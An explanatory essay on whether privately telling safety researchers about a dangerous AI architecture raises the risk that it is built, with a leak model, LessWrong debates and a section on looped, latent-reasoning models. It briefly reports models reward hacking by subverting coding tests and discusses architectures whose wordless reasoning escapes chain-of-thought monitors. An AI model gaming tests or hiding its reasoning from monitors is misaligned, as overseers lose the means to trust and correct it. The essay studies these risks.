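# Does telling safety researchers privately about a dangerous AI architecture make it more or less likely to be built?

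## The question and the three choices a discoverer has

Private disclosure of a dangerous AI architecture means telling a small, chosen group about the design on the understanding that they will not pass it on. People consider it when they think they have found a design that would be dangerously capable and do not want to publish it, but would still like help from safety researchers, who work inside and outside AI companies to keep advanced AI from causing harm. Whether private disclosure makes anyone safer is debatable, because the people who hear the idea can check it and prepare for it, but they can also build it or accidentally reveal it.

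On 16 October 2021, a user called Ozyrus raised the problem in a post titled "Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts" on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, and a memetic hazard is an idea that does harm by spreading. Ozyrus thought it might be possible to combine existing technology into an AGI within three to five years, or sooner if somebody put serious effort into it, but admitted that this was a bold claim and that the design might well not work. The thread was minor, with nine points and twelve comments listed on GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum. Ozyrus proposed to "covertly discuss it with the AI Safety crowd".

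Ozyrus gave two reasons. The first was to learn whether the idea was feasible. The second was to start work on aligning this particular system, or making it do what people want, which Ozyrus thought was much easier than aligning a system whose form nobody yet knows. A discoverer who only wants to check feasibility can disclose much less than one who also wants safety work to begin. A feasibility check might take one or two competent people and a few conversations, while safety work takes more people, for months, and they need the design in detail.

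### Silence, private disclosure and publication

Silence is the only one of the three choices that a discoverer can reverse, since they can still tell a colleague or publish later but can't take back what they have shared. One commenter in the 2021 thread had adopted silence as a personal rule. The commenter had specific views about what current AI lacks and which research would supply it, and reasoned that sharing them would speed up AGI a little if they were right and do nothing if they were wrong, so sharing had only a downside. This argument leaves out Ozyrus's second reason, since correct views would also be useful to safety researchers. The commenter partly conceded this and remained open to speaking up if they came across safety work that depended on the ideas.

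A discoverer who tells no one can still test the idea. Another commenter told Ozyrus to build a scaled-down version alone, arguing that experiments teach more than talk and that a small system with little computing power is safe. Others objected that somebody might see the work and scale it up, and that a small version may not reveal how a large one behaves. Ozyrus leaned toward building alone. A reply in the thread, which also appears in *All of Ozyrus's Comments + Replies*, describes research and prototyping already under way and a plan to continue with them until some of the hypotheses were proven. Testing in private can show whether the architecture is feasible without telling anyone, but it gives safety researchers no head start.

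A later episode shows how holding back an idea can fail. In spring 2023 Ozyrus posted *ICA Simulacra*, an essay written about a year earlier and kept unpublished for fear of "burning timelines", forum slang for shortening the time left before AGI. By then other people had proposed, built and tested similar systems, so Ozyrus judged that the idea was no longer secret, if it ever had been. Whether or not this was the idea from 2021, the year's delay had not stopped builders, meaning people or organisations with the means and the will to turn an idea into a working system. It had not obviously helped safety work either. In the comments Ozyrus asked whether anybody knew of existing safety research on such architectures, and elsewhere complained of seeing little effort on the problem. This is only one case, and nobody knows what a few well-chosen confidants would have done if Ozyrus had told them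 during that year.

If the discoverer tells safety researchers privately, they can find a fatal flaw in the idea, begin designing safeguards, or advise on whom to tell next. None of this can happen if the discoverer stays silent. But once other people know the idea, the discoverer no longer controls what happens to it.

Publication gives the idea to every safety researcher and every builder at once. Unlike private disclosure, it can reach people the discoverer has never heard of, one of whom may spot the fatal flaw or the fix. The commenter who recommended building also argued that a discoverer who cannot build the architecture is not at the top of the field, so the architecture is probably wrong and can safely be published. The reply in the thread was that an idea is only worth publishing if it has a meaningful chance of being right, and in that case the argument that publishing is safe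 no longer holds. That reply seems correct. The low prior should make a discoverer doubt the idea, but it is a poor reason to publish it. A discoverer also can't count on nobody reading the post. Another LessWrong user has asked whether, by 2027, somebody might use a language model to search an enormous number of old posts for good ideas that everyone had overlooked.

People keep raising versions of this problem. GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a question from October 2024 about how to find others who have had the same dangerous idea without revealing it to the public. More recently, a LessWrong user described a "weird AI-related idea" for getting current systems to interact with the world in a more humanlike way. The user doubted that an outsider could have found a real advance, but did not want to post the idea in case it was one. The options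 the user listed included posting it anyway, telling a friend closer to AI research, emailing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI), asking the chatbot Claude and following its advice, spending a week or more devising tests, and forgetting the idea. The user told the friend and then dropped it. Most such ideas probably end this way, after private disclosure to one person.

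### What kind of secret an architecture is

An architecture is the design of an AI system's parts, how they connect and how information flows between them. It doesn't include the system's training data, its size or its trained weights (the numbers that training produces). *ICA Simulacra*, for example, describes a design with a language model at the centre. The model receives a text in two parts, one stating the agent's identity, goals and taboos, the other describing its current surroundings. Its output goes to submodules that carry out actions such as typing or clicking, which change the surroundings, and the cycle repeats. The system periodically retrains on its own recent experience, which Ozyrus compared to sleep. Ozyrus estimated that, to work well, the system would also need longer inputs, new training data and far more computing power than was available. These requirements are separate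 from the architecture, which fits in a few pages.

That portability makes an architecture hard to keep in confidence. Stealing trained weights requires copying a very large file, but someone told about a design in conversation can remember it. Not every dangerous discovery is an architecture, though. *What should an Einstein-like figure in Machine Learning do?*, another LessWrong question, imagines an unknown researcher who finds tricks for training neural networks ten thousand times faster. Such tricks might apply to many architectures without being one themselves, but the researcher would face nearly the same dilemma about whom to tell.

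The general term for the danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it, is a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several entries in his typology apply here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Working code for the architecture would belong here.
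- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A short sketch of an architecture is mostly this.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something, even something already in print. An adversary has countless avenues to search, and a worried expert narrows the search.
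- A signalling hazard comes from what an act of communication suggests about the person communicating. Serious academics may avoid topics that attract cranks, and "I have designed an AGI" is a claim that attracts them. A discoverer may therefore struggle to get a hearing from exactly the people worth telling.

The attention hazard matters especially for private disclosure because, as Bostrom warned, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A confidant who reveals only that safety researchers are alarmed about some design has already leaked part of the secret.

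A narrower term, "exfohazard", means information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if widely known. The term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky (2022) wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear, such as a book's ending. His example of the other kind was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the recipe would not harm the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew it. (One commenter replied that people in biodefence already use Bostrom's broad term and should be left to keep it.) A dangerous architecture is both an information hazard and an exfohazard, but the second term makes it easier to see why a confidant might not keep the secret. Unlike someone who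 hears a spoiler, someone who hears a powerful AI design could make a career or a fortune from it, so keeping it secret runs against their own interest.

*Can knowledge hurt you?* (2025), an introduction to the subject, puts trade secrets in the same category as exfohazards, along with classified military plans. The grouping is reasonable up to a point, since in each case the harm comes from other people knowing. But a company guards a trade secret so that it can use the idea while its rivals cannot, whereas a discoverer who fears an architecture wants nobody to use it, at least until someone knows how to make it safe. A confidant who takes the design to an employer can turn it into a trade secret, which the employer's non-disclosure agreements will then keep from rivals while its engineers build it. Commercial secrecy can also hold back safety work. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment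 science*, guesses that AI companies have a store of alignment findings that they can never publish because the findings are too close to their commercial secrets.

A software vulnerability is a flaw in an existing product, which usually has a maker who can repair it. Someone who reports the flaw privately is waiting for a patch, and once users have installed it, the information becomes much less dangerous. By contrast, no company is responsible for an architecture that nobody has built, and no patch can stop the idea from working. Safety researchers may learn how to build the system more safely, but a builder who ignores their advice can still build the unsafe version.

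### Two meanings of risk

"Does telling people raise the risk?" combines two questions, whether somebody builds the architecture at all or builds it sooner, and how much harm it does once it exists. Private disclosure can reduce one of these risks while increasing the other.

Telling safety researchers could lower the chance of catastrophe even if it makes the architecture more likely to be built, as some invented figures illustrate. In this example, if the discoverer stays silent, there is a 40% chance that somebody builds the system within five years, and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. The overall chance of catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%. If the discoverer tells five safety researchers, the added danger of a leak raises the chance of building to 50%, but the researchers' preparations reduce the chance that a built system causes a catastrophe from 20% to 12%. The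 overall chance falls to 6%. If the preparations had reduced that chance only to 18%, the overall chance would have risen to 9%. With these numbers, telling the researchers lowers the overall chance only if their preparations bring the chance of catastrophe from a built system below 16%.

The two quantities also affect each other. If a leak causes the system to be built two years earlier, all safety researchers have two years less to work before it exists, including those who never heard the secret.

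Whether telling safety researchers privately makes the architecture more likely to be built depends heavily on what the discoverer would otherwise have done. Telling five people in confidence almost certainly makes it less likely to appear soon than publishing it would. But it's usually more likely to appear than if the discoverer had told no one, because more people could then build it or leak the idea. The main exception is when the discoverer was about to build or post it and a confidant talks them out of it.

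### Four premises

If the architecture would not work, the three choices differ little, apart from wasted time. If it would work, the case for telling safety researchers in confidence turns on four premises:

1. Advance knowledge of the design helps safety work.
2. Other people will find the idea soon anyway.
3. The confidants will not leak it.
4. The confidants will not build it.

If the first premise is false, telling safety researchers gains the discoverer only a second opinion. Ozyrus took the premise for granted. It is plausible for safeguards that depend on how a system's parts fit together, but less plausible for problems that any very capable system would pose.

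How long a secret lasts complicates the second premise. One person replied to Ozyrus that secrets don't last long. If so, a leak does little harm, because it only brings forward something that was about to happen, but the researchers who were told also have little time to use their head start. Private disclosure helps most when the idea will get out eventually, but late enough for safety researchers to finish something useful first.

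The third and fourth premises concern the confidants, and either can be false while the other is true. A careless person may leak a design without wanting it built, while a discreet one may tell nobody and start building it, perhaps sincerely believing that a careful builder should get there first. According to the same reply to Ozyrus, each person told is another who might act against the discoverer's wishes. Each new confidant adds to both dangers.

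## When telling a few people raises the risk: a worked calculation

The danger added by private disclosure depends largely on how soon someone else would have built the system anyway. A simple model makes this precise, though its numbers are only illustrative.

### The chance that somebody builds it

Suppose that people outside the secret find the idea and build the system at a rate of r per year. If r is 0.5, the chance that they succeed on any given day is about 0.5/365, and it stays the same every day until somebody does. The chance that nobody has built the system after T years is then e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. So if the discoverer stays silent, the chance that somebody builds it within T years is

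1 − e^(−rT)

Now suppose the discoverer tells n confidants, and each of them causes the idea to reach a builder at a rate of m per year. That could happen through a careless remark or through the confidant's employer, or the confidant could decide to build the system. For the system to stay unbuilt, the outsiders must fail and every confidant must keep the secret. Multiplying those chances together adds the rates, so the chance becomes

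1 − e^(−(r + nm)T)

Suppose five people are told, each with m = 0.02 (about a 2% chance per year), and the period is two years. If others are close behind, with r = 0.5, telling the five raises the chance that somebody builds the system from 63% to 70%, and the average wait falls from 2 years to 1.7. If nobody else is close, with r = 0.05, the chance rises from 10% to 26%, and the average wait falls from 20 years to 6.7. The five are equally discreet in both cases, but telling them adds more risk when r is low, because a leak only matters if it comes before someone else rediscovers the idea.

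*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses nearly the same formula to estimate how long a conspiracy could last before one of its members exposed it. Grimes derived leak rates between about 0.000004 and 0.00025 per person per year from three real scandals, far below 0.02. If those rates applied to confidants, telling five people would add almost nothing to the risk. But Grimes intended them as lower bounds, and calculated them by counting far more people than could have known each secret. For the PRISM surveillance programme, the count included all 30,000 staff of the US National Security Agency. Conspirators also have a shared reason to keep quiet, while a confidant may have something to gain from using the idea.

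Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, came to a similar conclusion about rediscovery without the algebra. An easily found hazard can be shared widely if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already or soon will. Publicising it is risky when there are many unsophisticated misusers, since most of them would never have found it alone. This suggests that an AI architecture that needs an enormous data centre is safer to discuss than one that runs on a home computer.

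### How much safer the system has to become

Let c be the chance that the system, once built, causes a catastrophe. As in the earlier example, the overall chance of catastrophe is c multiplied by the chance that somebody builds the system, so telling people lowers the overall chance only if it cuts c by a proportion greater than

1 − (chance of building under silence ÷ chance of building after telling)

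With r = 0.5, the necessary cut in c is 1 − 0.632/0.699, or about 10%. If c would otherwise be 20%, the safety researchers would have to reduce it to about 18%. With r = 0.05, the necessary cut is 63%, from 20% to about 7%. Five researchers with some warning might manage the smaller cut. The larger one would require a safeguard that removed most of the danger and that the eventual builder used.

The necessary cut also depends on how many people the discoverer tells. The table keeps m at 0.02 and the period at two years.

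| Confidants | Chance of building, r = 0.5 | Cut in c needed, r = 0.5 | Chance of building, r = 0.05 | Cut in c needed, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | none | 10% | none |
| 1 | 65% | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 66% | 4% | 16% | 42% |
| 5 | 70% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10 | 75% | 16% | 39% | 76% |

When nobody else is close, telling one person raises the necessary cut to 27%, while going from five confidants to ten adds only 13 percentage points. A discoverer in that position who tells one person just to get a second opinion therefore still takes a substantial risk.

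The result also depends on the two-year period. Over ten years with r = 0.5, somebody almost certainly builds the system whether or not the discoverer talks, and the necessary cut is below 1%. With r = 0.05, the necessary cut is still 49%. Somebody who cares only whether the system ever exists should use a long period, over which telling people adds little to the risk. A short period makes more sense for someone who expects the world to be much better prepared in a few years, and so values delay even if the system is eventually built.

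A discoverer will not know r, but the fact that nobody has built the system yet is evidence about it. Suppose the architecture works, its ingredients have been available for five years, and the discoverer initially considers r = 0.5 and r = 0.05 equally likely. The chance that the system would still be unbuilt is 8% at the higher rate and 78% at the lower one, so the discoverer should now favour the lower rate by about nine to one. This raises the necessary cut from 24% to 51%. Anyone who argues for telling people because others will find the idea soon therefore needs to explain why they haven't found it already. A good explanation would be that a crucial ingredient appeared only last month, since the earlier years without a system would then not be evidence of a low rate.

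### Confidants who persuade builders to wait

So far the model has assumed that confidants can only add to the chance that somebody builds the system. But confidants with influence over builders might persuade them to hold off, which would lower r. In the model, telling people makes the system less likely to appear whenever r falls by more than nm.

With five confidants, nm is 0.1. If r starts at 0.5, they need to lower it to below 0.4, so they would have to dissuade about a fifth of the outside builders. If r starts at 0.05, they cannot reduce the risk. Even if they stopped every outside builder, their own rate of 0.1 would leave an 18% chance that the architecture is built within two years, compared with 10% under silence. A single confidant, who adds only 0.02, would have to lower r by 40%, from 0.05 to 0.03, to break even.

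A confidant can safely argue against an architecture with builders who already have it, but asking other builders to avoid it means describing it to them, or at least hinting that it exists. This again favours telling people when others are close behind, because more builders will then already know what the warning would reveal.

### An idea that may not work

Let q be the chance that the architecture works at all. A lower q reduces the chance of catastrophe by the same proportion whether the discoverer stays silent or tells people. It therefore cancels out of the comparison and doesn't change how much the confidants must reduce c for telling to lower the risk. At r = 0.05, telling five people raises the risk if they reduce c by less than 63%, however unlikely the architecture is to work.

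A low q does change the decision when telling people has other downsides. If the design can't work, five researchers who spend months on safeguards for it will have wasted that time, and a lower q makes this more likely.

It also makes a feasibility check more attractive, if the confidants can tell a working idea from a broken one. They may not be able to do that by reading about it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which idea in each of 45 pairs from their own specialities had done better in published experiments. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance, although the experts mostly agreed with one another. These were difficult pairs, each taken from a single paper, and a fatal flaw in an ambitious design may be easier to see. Still, agreement among five confidants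 is weak evidence that an untested idea works.

A discoverer could ask an AI model first, which doesn't increase n, though the company running the model may keep a record of the conversation. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how proposed changes would affect performance on eight machine-learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes. All five models underestimated the largest changes, which matters here because a dangerous architecture would presumably produce a very large one.

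Holding m constant also leaves out a downside of confirmation. If the check succeeds, m probably goes up, because builders have little reason to spend money on a stranger's speculation but more reason to spend it on a design that five competent people have checked.

### Is sharing "all downside"?

The LessWrong commenter who stayed silent thought sharing was "all downside", because it speeds up AGI if the ideas are right and does nothing if they are wrong. The model supports this conclusion if sharing has no effect on c, because telling anyone then raises the overall risk for any positive q, n and m, whatever the value of r. But the commenter made an exception for safety work that depends on the ideas, and in that case sharing can reduce c. How much c must fall to justify sharing depends on r. When others are close behind, a 10% reduction is enough for telling five people to lower the overall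 risk. When nobody else is close, the commenter's silence looks sensible unless the expected reduction is very large.

The other premise, that sharing a wrong idea is neutral, is also doubtful. Sharing one can waste people's time, as above, or help a confidant find a right one. It can also do good, by showing the discoverer that there was nothing to fear. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in biology where secrecy made a false alarm harder to correct. In 2013, researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon. When other laboratories obtained strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the earlier findings, including the one about antitoxins. Someone who keeps an AI architecture secret could likewise worry for years about a design that a colleague would have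 quickly dismissed.

### "You are probably wrong, so publish"

The other commenter argues that a discoverer who can't build the system is probably wrong and can therefore safely publish. This follows only if being unable to build the system is strong evidence against the idea, and the remaining risk that the idea is right is too small to matter.

There is good evidence that most ideas fail, even those from specialists. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested 19 published changes to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Only two gave clear improvements after correction for the number of tests, and one of them failed to train properly in a larger model. That leaves one in 19, or about 5%, and that change raised average benchmark scores by less than one percentage point, far less than a design would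 need to turn existing technology into AGI.

A person's inability to build the system may not be much evidence about whether the idea is good. They may have the skill but lack the computing power, and a small test can understate an architecture's strengths. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, needed about 8 times as much computing power as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Someone limited to small experiments would have seen only part of the transformer's advantage.

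The argument fails mainly because of its other premise. Suppose the architecture has a 5% chance of working, which is generous for an outsider's design, and a 20% chance (c) of causing a catastrophe if built. Nobody else is close, so the yearly rate at which others would build it (r) is 0.05. Publishing a working idea adds 2 to that rate, meaning that builders typically take about six months. The chance of catastrophe within two years is then 0.1% with silence and about 1% with publication. Publishing multiplies the risk by ten even though the idea is 95% likely to be wrong. Publication would have to reduce c by 90% to make up for this, or by 36% if others were close behind (r = 0.5).

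The commenter could call publication safe only if q were tiny, perhaps one in a million, and being unable to build a system can't show that q is that small. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when the size of a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more damage than overestimating it.

### What the model leaves out

The required cut in c applies to every system built, including one built the week after the discoverer talks, but safeguards take time to develop. If the researchers need a year to develop them and r = 0.5, the safeguards must reduce the danger from systems built in the second year by 27%, compared with 10% if they had worked immediately. With r = 0.05, even perfect safeguards that arrived after a year would not be enough over two years, because the chance that somebody builds the system in the first year is 14% after telling, compared with 10% over both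 years if the discoverer stays silent. Over ten years at the same r, they could be enough, but they would need to remove 60% of the danger from systems built after the first year.

The number of people who know the secret may also grow. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) amended the original conspiracy formula because it holds only while that number is constant. If the number changes, the leak rate has to be summed over time. Suppose each person tells one other person a year, so that five confidants grow steadily to ten after one year and 20 after two. With r = 0.05, the chance that somebody builds the system within two years then rises from 26% to 41%, and the necessary cut rises to 77%.

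The model treats each confidant as a separate risk, but leaks may depend on one another. If five colleagues discuss the idea in one chat group, a single breach could expose it through all of them. This overlap lowers the overall risk if each person's own risk stays the same, because several leaks at once do no more harm than one. In the extreme case, the five count as a single confidant, and with r = 0.05 the necessary cut falls from 63% to 27%. But close contact can also raise each person's risk, for example if the confidants persuade one another that a careful team should build the system first.

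The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that rates are constant. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls this kind of process "memoryless", meaning that a secret that has lasted ten years is as likely to come out tomorrow as one that began today. Rediscovery is unlikely to work this way, since computing power gets cheaper and related research accumulates. If r rises over time, telling people may add less risk for a discoverer who waits, but it will also leave less time for safety work.

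The inputs come from the discoverer, who is likely to be overconfident. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, warns that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs. Overestimating q mostly wastes time, since q cancels out of the comparison. Overestimating the confidants' discretion is worse, because if m is 0.1 rather than 0.02, the necessary cut for five confidants rises from 10% to 27% when others are close, and from 63% to 86% when they aren't.

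If several people find the same idea and each decides alone whether to share it, the one who shares it will tend to be the one who most overrates the benefits, even if none of them is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world but judges an action's value with random error. If the action's harm equals the typical error, one person deciding alone would take it about 16% of the time. If four people each decide alone, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

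Bostrom and colleagues recommend requiring a bigger margin before acting. When true values vary as much as the errors do, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit is more than about half the typical error, and each of four only if it is more than the typical error. How far to trust this in practice is disputed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. But the discoverer's estimate of the safety benefit is this kind of error-prone guess. If the discoverer needs a 10% cut in c and expects 12%, the margin is probably smaller than the error in the guess.

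## What safety researchers can do with advance knowledge

People who favour private disclosure hope that safety researchers will check whether the idea works, start alignment research on the design, prepare tests and rules for it, and persuade builders to hold off. Of these, only persuasion makes the architecture less likely to be built. Alignment research, tests and rules can make the system less harmful once it exists. Checking whether the idea works does neither directly, but it lets the discoverer know whether the other steps are worth the effort.

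### What each benefit requires

Checking whether the architecture would work may require more than reading a description, since experts did no better than chance at comparing research ideas on paper. If the researchers who were told about it build a small version to find out, they turn a sketch into working code that could leak.

Alignment research on a specific design takes time and a detailed description. For it to help, the eventual builder must also make something close to the version the confidants studied and receive the safeguard in time. A promise of secrecy makes the safeguard harder to share, because readers of a paper on how to make an unusual memory system safe would learn a good deal about the system itself. The confidants may therefore have to keep the safeguard secret too, and hand it over only when a builder already has the design.

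Researchers can test an unbuilt system only by using a stand-in. Many proposed rules depend on tests. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, points out that if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a given level of ability, rely on accurate evaluations. Companies and legislators can't ban a design that nobody will describe to them, but they can regulate a property, for example by requiring developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. A researcher told in confidence could argue for that sort of rule without revealing the architecture that prompted it.

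To persuade a company not to build a dangerous architecture, safety researchers need access to the people who decide what it builds, and some assurance that rivals will hold off too. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all the leading AI companies pause certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume only after analysing it and taking precautions. This pause would come too late to stop the first version of a new architecture, because it begins only after someone has found the capability in a model. To stop the first version, researchers who know about the architecture would have to rely on argument, and they would risk revealing the design to builders who didn't know it.

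### Safety work that helps builders

The main objection to telling safety researchers is that working out how to make a design safe often shows how to make it work. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, who wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been very intertwined with general AI progress. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that trains a model towards the answers people prefer. It was also key to making the first AI assistants.

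Testing for a danger can also require researchers to build a little of what they are worried about. Barnes's *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* describes an early attempt to find out whether a language model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the test, the evaluators wrote a small amount of code that turned the model into something more like an agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps.

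A good safeguard can also remove a builder's reason to wait. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, a method for monitoring a dangerous architecture would be valuable to any company that wanted to use it. The method could make the system more likely to be built and less harmful if it is.

The common argument that safety researchers hardly speed up builders, who are already looking for the same improvements, is reasonable when many builders are working on the design, but not when only the discoverer and the confidants know about it. In that case, a better argument is that some safety work gives away very little. A test of whether people can follow a model's reasoning applies to many models and can be written without describing a new one, whereas getting a new design's memory to behave predictably is engineering that any builder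 would need. Confidants could stick to tests and general safeguards, but they would lose much of the benefit of knowing the specific design.

### The 2023 debate about language-model agents

In spring 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began turning language models into agents by adding software that let the models set subgoals, search the web and keep notes. Several people in AI safety had expected this and kept quiet, including Ozyrus, whose withheld essay described such a design. They now had to decide whether staying quiet was still useful.

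Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, thought that language models with added memory, planning and self-monitoring might well lead to AGI. He had limited his discussion of the idea because it seemed to be an information hazard, but by 2023 other people were building such systems, and published neuroscience already covered the principles. He also thought people might find these agents easier to understand and correct than other kinds of AGI, because they do much of their thinking in English. He conceded that the approach might bring AGI sooner, but wanted alignment researchers to prepare for it.

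Another reason Herd gave was that not discussing the idea had meant failing to think through its advantages and dangers. A few good confidants could have helped with that. Publication also reached people Herd would not have known to ask. Commenters suggested related safety work that Herd had missed, and Ozyrus offered to collaborate.

That July, Paul Christiano, who had helped to start ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, made a broader case for openness. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued for publishing what existing models and agents could and could not do, even if this drew more investment into AI. The published information would include small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the test results.

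Part of the argument was that agents are a relatively safe way to make AI more capable, because they work through steps that people can read and can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. Another part was that if companies neglected agents, easy improvements would pile up, and somebody would later make them all at once. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. Each later day would be about twice as valuable, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study and governments would be paying more attention, so the loss and gain would roughly cancel out. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about improving agents, and strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way of improving safety.

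The main benefit Christiano expected from sharing was that fewer people would underestimate AI. Developers who underestimate their own models take too few precautions, and governments respond to abilities they can see. The people pushing progress fastest would learn least, because they already had a good sense of what the models could do. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. ARC Evals was more guarded. The next day it published a description of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents.

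One commenter on Christiano's post thought that sharing was good overall, but expected companies to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, instead of assembling them from readable parts. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), which looks too optimistic. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that the company's models exploited loopholes when they had the chance, for instance by subverting the tests in coding tasks. But OpenAI caught this behavior by reading the models' written reasoning, which supports Christiano and Herd on the value of AI that thinks in words.

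Neither argument applies well to someone with a secret architecture. Herd published when the idea was already public. Christiano was writing about systems that already existed, and the largest benefit in that argument came from informing governments, companies and the wider research community, which a discoverer can't do by telling five people in confidence.

### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth is a better test of how useful advance knowledge is, because safety researchers discussed this architecture well before a leading company used it. The idea was public throughout, so the case shows what people can do with early warning, but not whether they would have kept a secret.

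An ordinary language model passes text through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred, to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. It then adds that token to the text and starts again. Hard problems need more steps than one pass allows, so current models write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and read them back in. This helps with safety because, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), information in a standard transformer can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the written text. A long enough piece of reasoning therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, where a person or another AI can look for signs of bad intentions.

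Recurrent depth adds another route back. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided their model into three groups of layers and ran the middle group in a loop. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. Two layers, the prelude P, turn the input text x into lists of numbers: e = P(x).
2. The model draws a random starting state, s₀.
3. Four layers, the core block R, combine e with the current state to produce a new one: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). The model does this r times, with the same weights each time.
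4. Two more layers, the coda C, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token: p = C(s_r).

The model has eight layers, but with 32 loops a token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. The model receives the input e again on every loop because otherwise the result would depend only on the starting state. Making that state random makes the model more likely to reach the same answer from any starting point. In training, Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with more or fewer. They also sent the training signal back through only the last eight loops, which reduced memory use.

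Geiping and colleagues' model had 3.5 billion parameters, or weights. Extra loops improved its results on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to a computing load equivalent to a 50-billion-parameter model's. Results on questions that needed little reasoning stopped improving after a few loops, while school mathematics problems benefited from more. The researchers hoped that the design would also capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning. It needed no special training examples of written reasoning and used less memory than long chains of thought. However, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each extra loop makes a looped model slower, and standard implementations store additional data for every loop.

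The danger depends on how many loops the model runs before it has to write something. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. It does eight layers of processing, so it can do no more hidden reasoning than an ordinary eight-layer model. A model that looped indefinitely could in principle work out an entire plan without writing any of it down.

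Safety researchers call this extended wordless reasoning "neuralese". *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a survey of the debate before Astra, set the boundary at 10,000 major calculations in sequence without readable text in between. An ordinary large model does up to about 500, at roughly five per layer. By the same count, Geiping's model does about 660 with 32 loops, well short of the boundary. A builder could get closer by adding loops, if training could make the extra loops useful.

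### From open papers to Astra

Looped models date back to at least 2019, the year *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives for the Universal Transformer, which reuses its layers in a loop. Geiping and colleagues released their own looped model in February 2025, along with its code and training data.

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of AI development. In the scenario, a leading company supplements its model's written reasoning with neuralese in March 2027, one of several breakthroughs that make the AI more capable. The scenario gave readers a vivid picture of why a company might do this.

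The warning from Korbak and colleagues followed in July 2025. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and included Pachocki and Kokotajlo. They cited Geiping's paper as an example of an architecture that might let models reason without putting any of their reasoning into words. They asked developers to measure how well monitors could follow a model's reasoning, to use the results in decisions about training and release, and to consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacked a readable chain of thought. A developer that released a model with such an architecture might document the decision in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

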